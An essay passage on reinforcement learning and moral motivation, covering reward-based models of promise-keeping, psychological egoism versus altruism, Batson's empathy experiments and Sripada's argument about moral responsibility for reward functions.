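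A large finite penalty often works just as well. If the reward at each step is at most 3 and γ is 0.9, everything the girl could gain is worth at most 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A penalty of 31 would then outweigh any gain from a breach she was sure of committing. Rosen and colleagues used a similar method to rank their norms.

A finite penalty cannot give a promise absolute priority when an action only risks breaking it. Suppose the girl wants to play football with the boy's treat in her pocket, and there is a 1 per cent chance of crushing it. The expected penalty is 0.31, so she will play if the game is worth more than that to her. If the promise took absolute priority, she would have to refuse however small the chance was. Almost anything she did might endanger the treat, so she could do very little, and few people would want to live by such a priority.

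Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), raise a problem that remains even when duties can be traded off. Philosophers usually think that reasons of different kinds can count for and against the same action. A reward is one number, so it can represent only how good the action is in one unspecified respect. Knoks and Slavkovik write about artificial agents, but the problem applies to any learner with a single reward.

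In a familiar example, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. She ought to save the child, but the promise still matters, which is why she feels that she owes her friend an apology. Suppose saving the child is worth 100 and breaking the promise is worth −5. Her reward is 95, the same as for a rescue worth 95 that broke no promise, so she can't tell from the reward alone that she has something to apologise for.

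The single number is a poor record of her reasons, but she doesn't have to lose this information altogether. She can remember the promise as part of her situation, and apologising can bring a separate reward. Fornari and colleagues' participants likewise kept money and pain apart.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer designs that keep several rewards separate. In one they discuss, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent has a separate reward function for each value and a fixed ranking of the values. The agent maximises the reward for the highest value first, and considers the next only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. This allows a duty to take absolute priority. But the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas people's priorities depend on the details. Saving a life matters more than keeping a promise to come to dinner, but a promise to give evidence at a trial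 may matter more than drying off a child who has stepped in a puddle.

Knoks and Slavkovik also want moral rewards kept separate from an agent's other goals. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although the game gave 200 points for eating a frightened one. The program inferred rewards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik object that these rewards mixed success in the game with moral penalties, so there was no separate moral standard for judging the program. A total reward in the brain would raise the same difficulty, because even if researchers could measure it exactly, they couldn't tell how much of it was moral.

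### Revenge for its own sake

An intrinsic reward isn't necessarily moral, since spite can be intrinsically rewarding too. Suppose a girl places a weight of −0.5 on a boy's welfare and gives up 1 to destroy a treat worth 3 to him. Her reward is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, which is enough to motivate her even if she gets nothing else from his loss. Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that revenge often involves a desire for another person's harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out, such a desire isn't self-interested, but it isn't a desire for anyone's well-being either. People may also want great art to survive, or want to do their duty, without wanting it for their own sake or anyone else's.

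The imaging studies can make people seem kinder than they are. Morelli and colleagues left out studies in which participants disliked, envied or were competing with the person who won, so their results don't cover responses to good fortune in those cases.

A moral reward must respond to the right things. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with someone who gives because it looks good, or because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is the same in each case, and a learner could in principle find any of these reasons intrinsically rewarding. In harder cases, people disagree about which things are right. One person may see her pleasure at a cheat's punishment as a sense of justice, while another sees it as spite, and a reward function does not determine who is correct.

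### The case for selfishness

Psychological egoism is the claim that everything people do is ultimately for their own benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning office building. An egoist might say that she wanted to enjoy being a hero or to avoid blame for leaving him, whether or not she realised it.

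The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire ultimate if a person doesn't have it merely as a means to satisfying other desires. Egoists think all ultimate desires are self-interested, while defenders of altruism think some are for another person's well-being.

Many arguments for egoism involve no evidence. One is that every motive belongs to the person who has it, so everyone acts for herself. This confuses whose desire it is with what the desire is for, and would make any possible action selfish. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* criticizes egoists for presenting a scientific theory of motives but seldom supporting it with experiments. He adds that philosophers would have no business objecting if egoists had good experimental evidence.

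Slote (1964), in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism*, tried to support egoism with evidence from psychology. He drew on Hull's drive theory and similar work by Skinner, in which reinforcement builds every other motive on a few selfish drives. A child might come to want her mother's happiness because a happy mother feeds her. Under these theories, a derived motive can never become independent of the original drives, so the child's concern for her mother will last only as long as it serves them.

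Harlow's experiments with monkeys were evidence against the short list of drives. The claim that learned motives depend on the original reward is stronger, since conditioned reinforcers usually fade without it. But a motive can depend on a reward without aiming at it. If the child no longer thinks about food when she tries to cheer her mother up, she isn't using her mother's happiness as a means to anything. Her desire is ultimate by the usual definition, even if it would eventually fade without the food.

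Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think the origin of a desire still matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard learning from reward as an egoistic way to acquire desires, because it evolved to benefit the learner and exists even in sea slugs. If a person wants others to do well because wanting it has benefited her, her desire has a selfish source. They nevertheless count the desire as a form of altruism, which they call non-classical. An inherited concern for unrelated people would be classical altruism if it evolved despite putting those who had it at a disadvantage.

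The psychologist Rachlin later offered an account based on reinforcement that also covers kind acts that bring no reward. He compared altruism to self-control, since a pattern of kind acts can benefit someone even when a single act is a loss. Suppose a girl loses 1 unit of value each time she shares a treat, but a reputation for always sharing is worth 15 units to her over ten occasions. Sharing all ten times leaves her 5 units better off. On each occasion, though, she would do slightly better by keeping her treat and hoping that nobody noticed, so she benefits only if she stops deciding case by case. This account explains how selfish rewards could maintain kindness, but it doesn't explain what the girl wants when she shares.

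The philosopher Carolyn Morillo made a more radical case in 1990, based on brain research. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner had found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a small electric current to certain parts of their brains. The current seemed to provide what rats normally get from food and water. Morillo argued that this internal "reward event", which she identified with pleasure, is the only thing anyone wants for itself, and that people value food, friends and justice because they cause it.

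Her theory fits the evidence for a common scale. If all that people ultimately want is one kind of event in their own brains, that would explain how they can compare chocolate with a friend's recovery. The theory also doesn't require people to think selfish thoughts. The girl may think only about the boy when she shares, yet share only because his smile triggers the event in her brain.

### What the reward is for

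Butler's best-known argument against egoism also starts from pleasure. A person enjoys revenge only because she wants her enemy to suffer, and enjoys a friend's success only because she wants the friend to succeed. Her pleasure depends on a desire for something else, so pleasure cannot be the only thing she wants.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson replied that a desire can come before a pleasure and still be a means to it. For example, a man who envies the fun that football fans have might try to care about a team so that he can have the same fun. Learning models raise another difficulty because reward comes before wanting in them. A baby's first taste of sugar is rewarding even though she has not learned to seek it. Similarly, a child might discover that she likes to see others happy.

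Timothy Schroeder's theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) offers another way to reach Butler's conclusion. In his view, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, so that the thought or sight of it produces a learning signal. The baby therefore already wanted sugar at the first taste. Effort and pleasure are normal effects of the desire, but neither is the desire itself. If a girl's reward system responds in this way to a boy's enjoyment, she wants the boy's enjoyment. The learning signal makes this a desire, but she doesn't want his enjoyment in order to get the signal.

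The theory also separates desire from habit. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in it. On Schroeder's account, the man has no intrinsic desire for radios to be on unless his reward system treats a radio being on as a reward. The imitators in Mauter and Liljeholm's model likewise copy others without finding it rewarding.

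Even a theory that reduces desire to pleasure can leave room for altruism. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. On that account, a woman who wants her friend to recover is disposed to feel pleasure when she imagines the recovery. Her desire is still for the recovery, because that is what she imagines.

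The two views differ, although Morillo could answer that Schroeder has only relabelled the facts. Suppose the girl has a welfare weight of 1, so that sharing is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to her and keeping the treat is worth 3. Someone offers her a pill. If she keeps the treat and takes the pill, her brain will produce a signal of 5, as if the boy had also received 2, but he will get nothing.

A girl who chooses by the signal she expects will take the pill, because she expects 5 from it and only 4 from sharing. A girl who judges each imagined outcome by what she cares about now will share, because an outcome in which the boy gets nothing is worth only 3 to her. The two girls have the same reward function and behave alike until somebody offers them the pill. If people ultimately want only the reward event, as Morillo holds, they should choose as the first girl does.

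### Shaped by reward or aiming at it

Learning from reward doesn't by itself make a learner willing to take the pill. Alex Turner, who studies artificial agents, argued this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He imagined somebody training an agent to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, which were about rubbish and bins. The agent might later work out that the button causes the strengthening, but it would not automatically want to press it, because nothing has yet strengthened a tendency to do so.

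The distinction helps against the egoist, but it depends on what the learner has experienced. If the girl tries the pill, the signal will reinforce taking it, as any other reward would. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cached value of taking it will pass 4 after eight pills, and if she relies on cached values, she will then stop sharing. Some people who try addictive drugs follow a similar course. A girl who foresaw this might refuse the first pill because she didn't want to become someone who ignored the boy. Her refusal would be hard to explain if she wanted only the signal.

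### Wanting without liking

In Morillo's argument, the event that attracts people to things is also the event that pleases them. Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues have since found that one can change without the other. Rats that have lost nearly all of the chemical dopamine stop seeking food and would starve if nobody fed them, but they still lick their lips at a sweet taste as other rats do. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine work harder than other mice for something sweet but show no more sign of enjoying it.

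In one experiment, rats learned that when a lever appeared, unbearably salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and they backed away from it. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it. They could not have been recalling a past enjoyment, because the salt water had been disgusting every time they had tasted it.

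These findings challenge the view that people want only the reward event, whether that event is pleasure or the signal that drives pursuit. Animals sometimes pursue things without pleasure. The signal need not feel good, so it is unclear why producing it should count as a benefit to the person. For example, a smoker who craves cigarettes she no longer enjoys isn't obviously serving her own interests by smoking.

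The findings weaken the idea that pleasure is the only ultimate aim, but they give less support to the idea that people are altruistic. The animals studied wanted food or salt for themselves, and craving something without enjoying it is no more generous than enjoying it. A person could have many ultimate aims besides pleasure and still care about nobody else.

### Taking Elaine's shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues spent decades testing specific egoist explanations of helping. One is that seeing suffering is unpleasant and people help to stop the feeling. If so, they should leave whenever leaving is easier than helping, just as a child with only a sympathy reward does best by turning away from a crying boy.

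In a 1981 experiment by Batson's team, students watched a recording of an actress, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she worked on a task. After two rounds, Elaine explained that a childhood accident had left her especially sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether she would take Elaine's place. The team told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told others that they could leave if they refused. They also showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them.

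| | Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | Elaine like the student (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18 per cent took her place | 91 per cent took her place |
| Had to keep watching | 64 per cent took her place | 82 per cent took her place |

Students with little empathy behaved as the egoist explanation predicts, and mostly left if they could. Those with more empathy helped about as often whether or not they could leave. In later experiments, Batson's group found the same pattern with other people in need and other ways to escape. But when the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, since a person can want to help Elaine and want still more to avoid severe pain.

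An egoist can reply that leaving the room isn't a real escape. Students who felt close to Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her, so that only helping her would end the unpleasant feeling. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this reply by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt empathy still tended to help. However, the test works only if participants believed what they were told, and people may doubt that an experimenter can make them forget.

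Batson's group also tested whether people help for fear of what others will think. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had a chance to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would find out if they refused. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered more help than those who had read the notes objectively, even when they thought a refusal would stay secret. This counts against fear of actual disapproval as the explanation, but the students could still have been motivated by imagining someone who would be proud of them.

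The egoist could adjust the explanation again by proposing that people who feel empathy want an inner reward that comes only when they believe the other person is better off. Such people would help Elaine whenever an altruist would, so researchers could not distinguish them from altruists by offering a different way to leave. The two groups would behave differently only if people could hold the belief without it being true, for example by taking a pill that made them certain Elaine was safe. An egoist who says that people would refuse even the pill, because refusing brings the greatest inner reward, is no longer making predictions and has returned to the kind of argument that Feinberg criticised.

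### Blame for a reward function nobody chose

Even if Schroeder is right that a girl who finds the boy's enjoyment rewarding really cares about him, she didn't choose her reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada asks when it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish an agent whose actions all come from reinforcement learning. Sripada concludes that such agents are not morally responsible for what they do, because they didn't choose what they find rewarding.

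Sripada imagines an agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might reach the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. The same is true of an agent with a bad reward function. Suppose a girl has a welfare weight of 0.4, so that sharing is worth 2.8 to her and keeping the treat is worth 3. She can share by miscounting, but in his terms she cannot share "knowingly and competently".

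She also cannot learn a better reward function, because her reward function determines which actions her learning treats as successful. Sripada allows that people come to find new things rewarding. In his example, a boy who enjoys his father's company and displays of athletic skill may grow attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and come to find their wins rewarding. But the boy did not choose the inborn tendencies that guided the attachment. Similarly, a child who learns to praise herself, as in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model, would not have chosen her initial responsiveness to praise.

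Sripada thinks this makes an old worry about free will more concrete. Peter van Inwagen argued that if the distant past and the laws of nature settle what people do, they aren't responsible for it. Galen Strawson argued that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the desires behind it. Sripada points only to a reward function that biology or somebody else fixed in advance, and that rules out knowingly doing better. He doesn't rely on van Inwagen's claim or Strawson's.

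He considers several changes that might make the agent responsible for its actions. A vastly larger world would give it room to plan and deliberate, but it would use its planning to get more cheese. Choosing at random now and then would only make it less predictable. Choosing among several reward functions would require a higher-order reward function, which would also be fixed in advance.

A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, and leave it to work out what that is. It might first think that it may deceive others for its own gain, then ask whether everyone could act on that principle, and reject it. Sripada replies that an agent rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require could go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion, but would have no motivation to act on it.

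Sripada also discusses an analogy with belief, which suggests that agents with different rewards might eventually arrive at the right aims. In Bayesian learning, a person starts with some degree of confidence in each possibility and revises it as evidence comes in. People who start far apart will end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, provided nobody began with complete certainty. Sripada answers that the analogy matches up the wrong parts. Starting beliefs correspond to the first estimates of value, which experience corrects. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, such as a rule that penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it happens. Evidence changes her forecasts but not the rule that scores them.

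The argument is strongest for an agent whose reward function contains nothing good, but most people who behave badly aren't like that. The girl with a weight of 0.4 does care about the boy, and would share if she had to give up a little less. Many philosophers think that a person is responsible for an action precisely when it comes from what she cares about, so they would take "she couldn't share because she wanted the treat more" as a reason to blame her. Sripada needs to explain why a fixed reward function excuses her when an ordinary strong desire doesn't.

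His argument also assumes that human beings are entirely reinforcement learners, which he calls an open empirical question. Turner's distinction raises a further doubt. "Competently" here means in the way that brings the most reward. But if a learner's aims can differ from the reward that trained them, she could knowingly choose a less rewarding action without making a mistake by her own standards.

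Even if Sripada is right, blame could still be useful. A scolding worth −2 lowers the value of keeping the treat, so the girl may share next time even though her reward function has not changed. Parents who blame a child to teach her don't need to believe that she deserved it. Sripada's argument is a problem only for blame that people think a wrongdoer deserves whether or not it will teach her anything.
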